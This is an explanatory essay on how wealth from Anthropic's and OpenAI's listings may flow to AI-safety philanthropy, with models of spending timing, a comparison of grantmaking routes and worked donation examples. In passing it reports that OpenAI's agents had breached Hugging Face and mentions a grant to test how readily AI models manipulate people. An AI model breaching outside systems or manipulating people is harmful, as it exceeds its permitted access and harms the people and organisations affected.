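The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company as it stood in June. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. If the starting point is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company, and AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that such companies, unlike American foundations, don't have to pay out a minimum share of their assets every year or publish tax returns. So although this money is legally the furthest along, it could still take years to reach a charity.

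About half of Anthropic's staff have joined the donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The amounts in the table are scaled down from a TechCrunch estimate that assumed a price of $95. Most holders cannot sell or give away their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, or until mid-May 2027 at the latest. Many will then use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction at once and choose the charities later. These accounts don't have to pay out a minimum each year either.

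The founders' pledge is the largest of the Anthropic items and the least certain. Anthropic's listing documents describe it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom. The founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) gives the current value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI as $130 billion, but AFP dates that figure to the company's restructuring in 2025. Investors later valued OpenAI at about $850 billion, which would make the foundation's 26% stake worth about $220 billion.

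Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection from a model that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of at least $37 billion a year, the Associated Press reported.

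As a rough check, the table's rows add up to about $390 billion, so donors would have to pay out around 10% a year to reach Berger's figure. At 5%, the usual legal minimum for an American foundation, they would give about $20 billion a year. Donors with new fortunes also tend to give slowly at first. The Navigation Fund, which the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb endowed with about $1 billion, gave away $4 million (0.4% of the endowment) in its first year and more than $60 million (about 6%) in 2025.

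### The part that could reach AI safety

Berger's $40 billion covers every cause, from hospitals to animal welfare. Nobody has published a forecast of how much will go to AI safety, but some of the holdings are more likely than others to fund it.

The Public Benefit Fund looks unlikely to give much to AI safety. Anthropic writes that it will keep most of its safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value. The possible uses it mentions for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The OpenAI Foundation has hired a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker to lead its life sciences work, which suggests a focus on health.

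Anthropic's employees and founders are more promising, since many have ties to effective altruism and joined a company that talks a lot about safety. Suppose the employees' shares and the match, together about $70 billion, pay out 5% a year, and 5% of that goes to AI safety. The field then gets $175 million a year. If they pay out 10% and 20% of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $1.4 billion a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Including the founders raises the range to roughly $0.5–3.8 billion a year. These percentages are guesses, but even the low end would make Anthropic's employees and founders the second-largest source of donations to the field.

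The money will probably not spread evenly across the field. Several people in the forum discussion of the listing expected donors from Anthropic to favour technical research and avoid groups that want to halt AI development. Anthropic does fund some political work, having given $40M this year to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards. But a group that campaigns against companies like Anthropic can expect little from Anthropic's shareholders, so its next dollar may be worth nearly as much in 2028 as it is now.

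### The case for giving now

If the field's income doubles or triples, the next dollar will pay for weaker projects than it does today. Anthropic's employees would presumably like to fund some of today's better projects, but most of them can't before spring. A donor with cash can fund those projects now, even with much less wealth than the employees have.

The shortage of grantmakers complicates this argument. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025, and they handled more than $140M that year, or about $47M each. At that rate, another $2 billion a year would require more than 40 additional investigators. One of the organisation's staff guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. A separate count found that few of them had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism.

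The new money may arrive faster than anyone can direct it to good projects, and some of those projects may stay unfunded even when the field has plenty of money. That weakens the case for hurrying, because a donor who can find such projects without help will still find them in 2028. But there is more reason to spend now on work that helps later donations do more good, such as training grantmakers or advising Anthropic's staff before their shares unlock. Without good advice, some staff may leave their money in donor-advised funds indefinitely.

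Having more grantmakers seems to help. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size in a year, and its grants rose from $40M to $140M. The team judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, staff time had limited its giving, rather than a lack of good projects. But the team was assessing its own grants within a year of making them. Very large grants also need fewer staff per dollar, as Resolution's $160M showed, but a funder short of staff may then favour large organisations over better small ones.

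Grantmakers also need organisations to fund. Most funders wait for applications, but Coefficient Giving is also trying to create new organisations through Project Tailwind, its call for founders. This could slow the fall in marginal value. If the best remaining gaps at existing organisations yield 15 units of good per $1M, a new organisation whose first $1M yields 30 would be a better use of the money. But a new organisation needs time to hire and find its direction, and when a founder leaves a good safety job, the field loses the work they did there. The project is too new for anyone to know whether its founders will be ready when the shares unlock.

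Timing matters most for work that shapes institutions. A law or a testing agency's mandate is easier to influence while people are still drafting it, and fewer interests compete for attention early on. In 2022, researchers estimated that a dollar could buy 60% as much influence over AI development as it could in 2015, and that this might eventually fall to 2%. They also thought that influence halves in about three years, as new companies overtake the ones that safety advocates know. Influence is therefore cheaper early on, but it lasts only if it produces something durable, such as a statute.

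### The case for waiting

A donor who waits can learn more, and some of the most useful information will arrive soon. The Transformative AI Fund's first report and Giving What We Can's next round of evaluations are both due before Anthropic's employees can sell their shares freely. Other information will take much longer. FutureSearch's forecasts, for example, don't resolve until the end of 2028, and the new money may have arrived by then.

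Waiting also protects against a repeat of 2022. In October 2026 Chen wrote a list of questions for a strategy meeting and collected comments from about five people, then published it in November for the Effective Altruism Forum's Funding Strategy Week. The first question is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. This is weak evidence, but the commenter is generally optimistic about these companies.

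Chen also suspects that two of the field's funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz, depend heavily on AI investments. Tallinn's own account supports this. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion of his early investment in Anthropic, he describes his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and says that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, another funder, have acted similarly. A crash could therefore hit the old donors and the new ones at the same time. It would also shrink the money for independent checks on AI companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds and which OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had breached the company Hugging Face.

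Tallinn sees an advantage in this link because his giving rises with his wealth, and he thinks it is needed more when AI advances faster. Similarly, one of Chen's commenters said that money might be worth much less after a crash. If the companies fail because progress has stalled, there is more time to deal with the danger.

But AI companies can lose their value for other reasons. Chen's example is a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's model. AI progress would then continue while much of the safety funding disappeared, and cash held outside AI shares would be unusually valuable. Where a waiting donor keeps the money therefore matters a great deal, because AI shares offer no protection against the event that would make waiting worthwhile.

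### A model of spending over time

In 2022 two researchers built a model of how fast a funder should spend to improve the chance that human-level AI turns out well. It treats everyone who pays for AI safety as one funder with a stock of money M, who each year spends some on research (x_R) and some on influence over AI developers (x_I). The rest earns a return r. With the researchers' best guesses filled in, the stocks change each year by

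dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 · c(t) − 0.25·I

R is the stock of useful research, which loses 3% of its value a year. I is the stock of influence, which loses 25% a year but is easier to build for a funder who already has some. The factor c(t) falls as more groups compete for influence. R and I combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. The best plan maximises

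∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−0.02t) dt

where Q(t) is the chance of success if human-level AI arrives in year t, p(t) is how likely it is to arrive then, and the last factor allows for other disasters.

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 make returns diminish within each year. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Spending $100M in each of two years therefore produces about 62% more research than spending $200M in one year. This favours steady spending over a large sum at the end, unless the return on savings is very high or the early work soon loses its value.

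The model's best spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as shares of the funder's capital, were roughly these.

| Median date for human-level AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The researchers estimated that the field was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, and tentatively concluded that it should spend at least 5%. When they checked this by drawing nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was a more modest 4% to 6%. The gain from following the best plan over spending a constant 4% ranged from under 2% to about 39%, and was largest where human-level AI comes early.

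A reviewer raised two objections that matter to an individual donor. One is that when a donor controls only part of the field's money, other funders react to each gift. The reviewer had modelled the problem as a game between funders and reached different conclusions. The researchers replied that modelling a single funder was accurate enough, because donors to AI safety largely share a goal.

The reviewer also objected to how the model handles a "fire alarm", a short period in which everyone knows that human-level AI is about to arrive and the funder can spend its reserves. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. The relative value of the two periods therefore changes about 32-fold when spending is measured in dollars instead of millions of dollars, though the choice of unit should make no difference. The main results avoid this error because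 they leave out spending after the alarm, but the reviewer thought the model had enough mistakes to make its numbers unreliable.

One reader doubted that spending much faster could do good, because funders might already be paying for every project that does more good than harm, and a reputation for extravagance could do damage. The researchers thought the model's biggest weakness was that it hardly accounts for safety research that others pay for. They also noted that it assumes returns diminish at the same rate over time, although a shortage of people to vet projects could ease.

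Several of the model's inputs have changed since then. The researchers assumed the funder had $4 billion, with a plausible range of $1 billion to $15 billion, based on a total that still included Bankman-Fried's fortune. If a tenth of what Anthropic's founders and employees have promised goes to AI safety, that alone would be about $19 billion. In the model, a richer funder spends a much larger share each year. Anyone who still expects human-level AI around 2030 now has about four years left, not eight. AI agents let money buy research more directly, which may raise the exponent of 0.3. All of these changes favour faster spending. Two others are harder to judge. Companies and governments now do far more safety research of their own, and influence has become more expensive as technology companies pour money into elections.

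Coefficient Giving seems to have sped up its giving. It expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is a quarter of the $4 billion in capital that the model assumes. That is close to the model's spending rates for a 2030 arrival, though Coefficient Giving's capital has probably grown too.

### A dollar today against a dollar in two years

A donor can make the comparison without solving the full model. The value of waiting t years, relative to giving now, is

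(1 + r)^t × m × g

where r is the yearly return on the saved money, m is the later marginal value as a share of today's, and g is the factor by which better information improves the choice.

Suppose a donor's money earns 10% a year, so that $1 becomes $1.21 in two years, while yearly spending on AI safety rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. Whether giving now or later does more good then depends on the elasticity of returns, η.

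| | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value after two years (m) | 46% | 64% |
| Value of waiting with no new information | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Growth in spending at which waiting breaks even | 31% | 61% |

On these assumptions, the dollar does more good if given today, even though it would grow if held. Waiting does more good only if the field's spending grows by less than about a third, or by less than about three-fifths at the higher elasticity. Counting cumulative spending, which suits research better, changes the result little. If the field has spent $3 billion so far and spends $5 billion over the next two years, waiting does 0.61 times as much good as giving today at an η of 0.3.

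The same arithmetic applies to advising new donors. With η at 0.3, $1M spent on advice today does as much good as $1M of ordinary grants if it brings the field an extra $2.2M in 2028. That $2.2M is a tiny part of what Anthropic's employees have pledged, though the donor funding the advice should also count what that money would have done elsewhere.

A possible crash in AI shares narrows the gap between giving now and waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shares collapse and yearly spending on AI safety falls to $500 million. In that case, a saved dollar earns nothing but keeps its value, and at an η of 0.3 it does 62% more good than a dollar given today because money is scarcer. Including this chance raises the value of waiting from 0.56 to 0.67 times the value of giving now. The chance of a crash would have to exceed 41% for waiting to be better on this ground alone. If the donor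 holds AI shares that lose 80% of their value, the crash makes waiting worse. And if a dollar does only half as much good after a crash because the danger is further off, giving now is better however likely the crash is.

Information can matter more. If one of two programmes is 2.4 times as good as the other (the gap left after shrinkage in the earlier example), a donor who can't tell which is better and picks at random gets 1.7 units of good on average instead of 2.4. Learning which is better therefore multiplies the expected good by 1.41. Together with the 10% chance of a crash, this brings the value of waiting to 0.94 if η is 0.3 and to 1.18 if η is 0.6. A 10% chance that advanced AI arrives within the two years, too early for the saved money to help, lowers these values to 0.85 and 1.06.

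A two-year wait makes sense mainly for a donor who thinks returns fall slowly and expects to learn a lot. A six-month wait is much easier to justify. At the same return, with an η of 0.3 and 20% growth in the field's spending over those six months, the value of waiting is 0.92, so what the donor learns has to improve the choice by only about 8%.

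## Choosing where to give, with one donation worked through

A fund pools donations, and its staff choose the recipients. Examples are the Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Manifund gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, many of whom have other jobs in the field. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, and Lightcone Commons lets them follow evaluators of their choice. A donor can also search grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money, or pick an organisation without help. In a donor lottery, people pool their gifts and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole pot.

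### What each route costs and reveals

These were the terms in December 2026. "Ask" marks a figure that a donor should get in writing first.

| Route | Usual minimum | Fee | Who decides | What donors can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | none | ask | full-time staff | most grants, plus quarterly reports |
| Founders Pledge's fund | ask | ask | its researchers | a public list of grants and sums |
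| Manifund | about $50,000 a year | 5% | regrantors | every grant, usually with reasons |
| Lightcone Commons | $100,000 a year | 5% on top of grants | the donor, or evaluators the donor picks | all applications, almost all evaluations |
| Longview Philanthropy | $100,000 a year | ask | the donor, or staff for its private funds | private reports |
| grantmaking.ai | none to browse | none to browse | the donor | public project profiles and reviews |
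| Donor lottery | set by the organiser | payment fees | the winner | the winner's grants |
| Own pick | none | none | the donor | whatever the organisation will share |

The small grants described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* suit donors who want to support new projects they would not otherwise hear of. Founders Pledge makes fewer, larger grants. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* describes five of them, worth about $1.16M in total. The largest gave FAR.AI $500,000 to test how readily AI models manipulate people, and the smallest paid $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. Founders Pledge also offers on its website to double donations this giving season. A match does extra good only if the matching donor would otherwise have spent the money on something worse.

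Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most people in a field know of a few good projects that nobody has funded, and then run out. The evidence is weaker. Manifund's favourite example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023. Because Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which won the $160M grant, Manifund values that early stake at $7.6M, more than the whole programme has given out. But that figure measures how much money later funders put in, not how much good the grants did, and it describes the best of more than 300 grants.

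Donors with at least $50,000 can also use Manifund to make grants they choose themselves. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, the organization handles contracts and payments, which helps with grants to individuals and new groups that most donor-advised funds can't pay directly.

Longview's service is for people who already accept the case for work on AI risk. In its announcement, Longview promises them its grantmakers' top recommendations and access to the private Frontier AI Fund. Donors who give more than $1M a year also get introductions to experts, checks on grantees and assessments of impact. Longview shares reports on its private funds only with donors, which lets those funds support confidential or riskier projects (Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*). Longview's public fund for everyone else granted about $3.5M from some 2,000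 donors, or roughly $1,750 each. Longview is closing that fund because running it took sustained attention and Longview thinks it is better at advising major donors (*Emerging Challenges Fund*).

For small projects, grantmaking.ai may be the most useful place to look. Its first round offered $1M in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with Manifund paying them out. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch as reviewers, all of whom are also Manifund regrantors. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, advises its successor and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. A donor who finds the same project recommended in two places should therefore check whether the same person made both recommendations.

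### Outside checks on the grantmakers

The independent evaluations come from Giving What We Can and cover funds that are closing. It recommended Longview's public fund partly because it found the grantmaking processes solid, according to Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much good the next dollar does. Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund and the Founders Pledge fund on its donation platform without recommending either, because it hasn't evaluated them. It also runs its own pooled fund for catastrophic risks, but will probably hold some of the money received since October until it finishes its next round of evaluations.

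Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, that the money mostly circulates within a small, privileged community. It also criticizes Manifund for hiring Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda Research who was convicted of fraud, as an administrator. The overlap among reviewers gives the charge of insularity some support, as do the reasons regrantors publish on Manifund. Lauren Mangla, for example, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed working for a group that had joint projects with it. Such disclosures let donors discount a recommendation, which is harder with a private report. Jacobin's argument that AI safety can't be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion is weaker, because that figure is investors' valuation of an AI business, not a safety budget.

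### When to let someone else choose

Delegating makes sense unless the donor knows something that the grantmaker doesn't. A donor can check by writing that knowledge down in a paragraph, as if to send it to the fund, and asking whether it would be news to the staff. Two years of working with a founder would probably give the donor something new to tell them, but reading the founder's website would not. Even *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* concedes that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund does. Parikh goes further in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, arguing that full-time grantmaking leaves people little time to develop a deep understanding of any area. An engineer who works on a problem every day may well see something that a busy grantmaker misses.

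A donor also has to consider whether the sum justifies the hours. If research takes h hours, an hour is worth c dollars and the gift is G dollars, the research has to raise the good done by at least

h × c / G

Lightcone Commons suggests spending 50 hours judging applications, which would cost $2,500 at $50 an hour. That is 12.5% of a $20,000 gift but 0.05% of a $5M gift. Funders who bring an evaluator they already trust may need only 2 to 3 hours. Someone who already knows an organisation well also needs far fewer than 50 hours, which is the main reason a small donor might sensibly choose where to give alone.

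Public lists save some time, but they go out of date. Mowshowitz had no time in 2026 to update his list, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). In that post, he told readers to fund only work they themselves consider effective, whatever his own opinion of it.

A donor lottery reduces the time a donor can expect to spend on research. A $20,000 entry in a $200,000 pot gives a 10% chance of directing all of it. The donor still directs $20,000 on average but does the research only after winning, so a 40-hour research project takes 4 hours on average. Neel Nanda made this case in reply to *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort*, in which AnonymousEAForumAccount (2025) doubted that a random winner could beat a professional fund manager without perhaps 500 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that work would cost $25,000, an eighth of the pot. Nanda pointed out that the winner can give the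 pot to a fund and will then have lost almost nothing by entering. AnonymousEAForumAccount worried that winners would overrate their own judgement, and noted that none had published an account of their choices since the 2018–2019 lottery.

The dispute has little practical importance for now. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) records 16 lotteries since 2018 with $4.7M in winnings, the last in January 2025. Donors who want another may have to organise it themselves. Lotteries were already a poor fit for donors with an unusual idea that nobody else would fund, and *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* advises them to support the idea directly, since this adds variety to what gets funded.

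### A $20,000 donation

In this made-up example, a donor has $20,000 and is choosing between a fund and a three-person research group founded by a former colleague. The group did 60 units of good last year on $300,000. With another $20,000, it would pay a contractor to finish a tool for testing AI models, which two outside teams have asked to use.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Value of the fund's next dollar in 2025 | 50 units per $1M |
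| Growth in the field's spending since then | 2.6 times |
| Elasticity of returns (η) | 0.5 |
| Fund's running costs | 5% of the gift |
| Good the group would do with the $20,000 | 2.5 units |
| Spread of true values between projects (τ) | 0.5 powers of ten |
| Error in the donor's estimate (σ) | 0.5 powers of ten |
| Displacement at the group (d) | 0.5 |
| Value of other funders' alternative grants (W) | 20 units per $1M |
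| Extra delay before the group's work starts | 6 months |
| Yearly discount on research | 20% |

The fund's figure is a year old, so the donor first adjusts it for the growth in spending and then subtracts the running costs. To keep the example short, we assume nobody else gives the fund less because of this gift.

| Fund | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for date | 50 × 2.6^(0.5 − 1) = 50 × 0.62 | 31 units per $1M |
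| Subtract running costs | 31 × 0.95 | 29.5 units per $1M |
| Multiply by the gift | 29.5 × 0.02 | 0.59 units |

For the group, the donor starts by estimating the value of the tool and ignores last year's average. The donor then shrinks that estimate toward a typical value. The fund's 31 units per $1M is a reasonable choice, because its borderline grants go to similar projects. Next, the donor uses the displacement formula to count the value of what the group's main funder does with the money it saves. Finally, the donor accounts for delay, because the contractor isn't free until summer and the work will start six months later than work paid for by the fund.

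| Group | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value the next step | 2.5 ÷ 0.02 | 125 units per $1M |
| Find the share of the gap to keep | 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.5 |
| Shrink the estimate | 31 × (125 ÷ 31)^0.5 | 62 units per $1M |
| Apply displacement | 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 20 | 41 units per $1M |
| Adjust for date | 41 × 0.8^0.5 = 41 × 0.89 | 37 units per $1M |
| Multiply by the gift | 37 × 0.02 | 0.74 units |

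The group comes out about 25% ahead, a much smaller lead than in the first estimate of 125 against 31. The extra 0.15 units are worth as much as another $5,000 given to the fund, so at $50 an hour the donor could spend up to 100 hours on the choice before the research cost more than it gained.

### When the choice reverses

The donor knows least about σ and d. A friend's estimate may be less accurate than it seems, and the main funder may not have decided how it will respond. This table shows the group's value in units per $1M after all the adjustments. The fund is the better choice wherever the figure is below 29.5.

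| Error in the estimate (σ) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | The fund wins if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 37 | 25 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 30 | 23 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | 33 | 27 | 22 | 0.38 |

If d is 0.5, the choice reverses once σ exceeds about 0.8. If d is close to zero, the group is the better choice in every row, and if d is close to 1, the fund is. The donor can do little about σ in an afternoon, but may be able to find out d by emailing the founder to ask how the main funder sets its grant.

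The typical value may also be too high. The fund turns down many applicants, so projects like this one may usually do less good than the grants it barely accepts. If the typical value is half as high, at 15.5, the shrunken estimate falls from 62 to 44 and the final figure to just under 29. The fund then comes out slightly ahead, and the donor could reasonably choose either.

### The same choice with $5M

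A gift of $20,000 barely changes the value of the next dollar at either recipient, but a gift of $5M changes it so much that multiplying the gift by the starting value per dollar no longer gives an accurate estimate of the good it does.

Suppose the fund's budget is $1M and its own returns also have an elasticity of 0.5. The total good it does is then 59 × √S, where S is its budget in millions, which gives the starting rate of 29.5 units per $1M. Raising the budget to $6M adds 59 × (√6 − 1), or about 86 units. At the starting rate, the extra $5M would have added 5 × 29.5, or about 148. At $6M, the fund's next dollar yields only 12 units per $1M, less than the 20 that large funders get from their own next grants.

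The research group runs out of uses for money sooner. Small organisations sometimes publish how much they can use. In *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the shipping-policy group Balsa Research writes that $250,000 would keep it running with an added editor, and that $650,000 would fund as much growth as it considers realistic in a year. Most of the difference would pay for two analysts at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at $80,000. A $5M gift would be nearly eight times what Balsa thinks it can use in a year.

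Suppose the value of the next dollar at the research group, after all the adjustments, falls in a straight line from 37 units per $1M to zero once the donor has given $400,000. The donor should stop giving to the group, and to the fund, when the next dollar at each is worth 20 units per $1M. The rest can go to the kind of large grants that other funders make. That field spends $1 billion a year, so another $5M adds only 0.5% and barely changes the value of the next dollar there.

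| Recipient | Sum | Average value | Units of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | $0.18M | 28.5 per $1M | 5 |
| Fund | $1.18M | 23.8 per $1M | 28 |
| Large grants | $3.64M | 20 per $1M | 73 |
| Total | $5M | 21.2 per $1M | 106 |

Splitting the gift does 24% more good than giving everything to the fund. It does only 6% more than putting everything into large grants, because most of the money goes there anyway.

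If displacement (d) is 0.5, a gift of $180,000 would lead the group's main funder to withdraw $90,000. If that funder gives only $100,000, it can withdraw at most another $10,000, so d falls as the gift grows further. But a donor this large can ask other funders what they plan and agree with them on who pays for what. A small organisation that gets most of its income from one new donor may also struggle when that donor leaves, which is a reason to pay in yearly instalments.

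With $5M to give, professional help becomes easy to justify. Lightcone Commons would take about $240,000 at its standard rates, though it lowers its fees for large sums, and that is worth paying if its evaluators improve the grants by more than 5%. A budget this large affects regranting more than the fee suggests. In 2025, Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2M, about $150,000 each. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5M and start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. One donor could fund all of that, but Manifund bases its case for regranting on the first $100,000 each regrantor gives, and many would then be well past that amount.

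### Errors and how they show in the numbers

Each row makes one mistake in the $20,000 example and leaves everything else unchanged. The values are in units per $1M.

| Error | Group | Fund | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 29.5 | |
| Starting from the group's average of 200 | 44 | 29.5 | The value per dollar is the same for $20,000 and $5M |
| Leaving out shrinkage | 65 | 29.5 | The options with the least evidence keep coming first |
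| Ignoring displacement | 56 | 29.5 | News about the main funder's plans changes nothing |
| Treating displaced money as wasted | 28 | 29.5 | Full displacement gives a value of zero |
| Multiplying the next step by η | 29 | 29.5 | The estimate falls although the plan is the same |
| Using the 2025 figure without adjustment | 44 | 47.5 | The estimate is older than the field's latest budget |

In the last case the group's figure rises as well, because the donor is now shrinking its estimate towards 50 instead of 31.

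Leaving out shrinkage makes the group look more than twice as good as the fund, a gap large enough that a donor might be suspicious. Treating displaced money as wasted, counting diminishing returns twice and using old figures are harder to catch, because each reverses the choice by a margin so small that the result looks reasonable. The best protection is to write out every line for both options and check that each adjustment either appears on both sides or has a reason not to. Mistakes with units are easier to find. Comparing the group's 2.5 units for $20,000 directly with the fund's 31 units for $1M makes the group look 50 times worse than it should.
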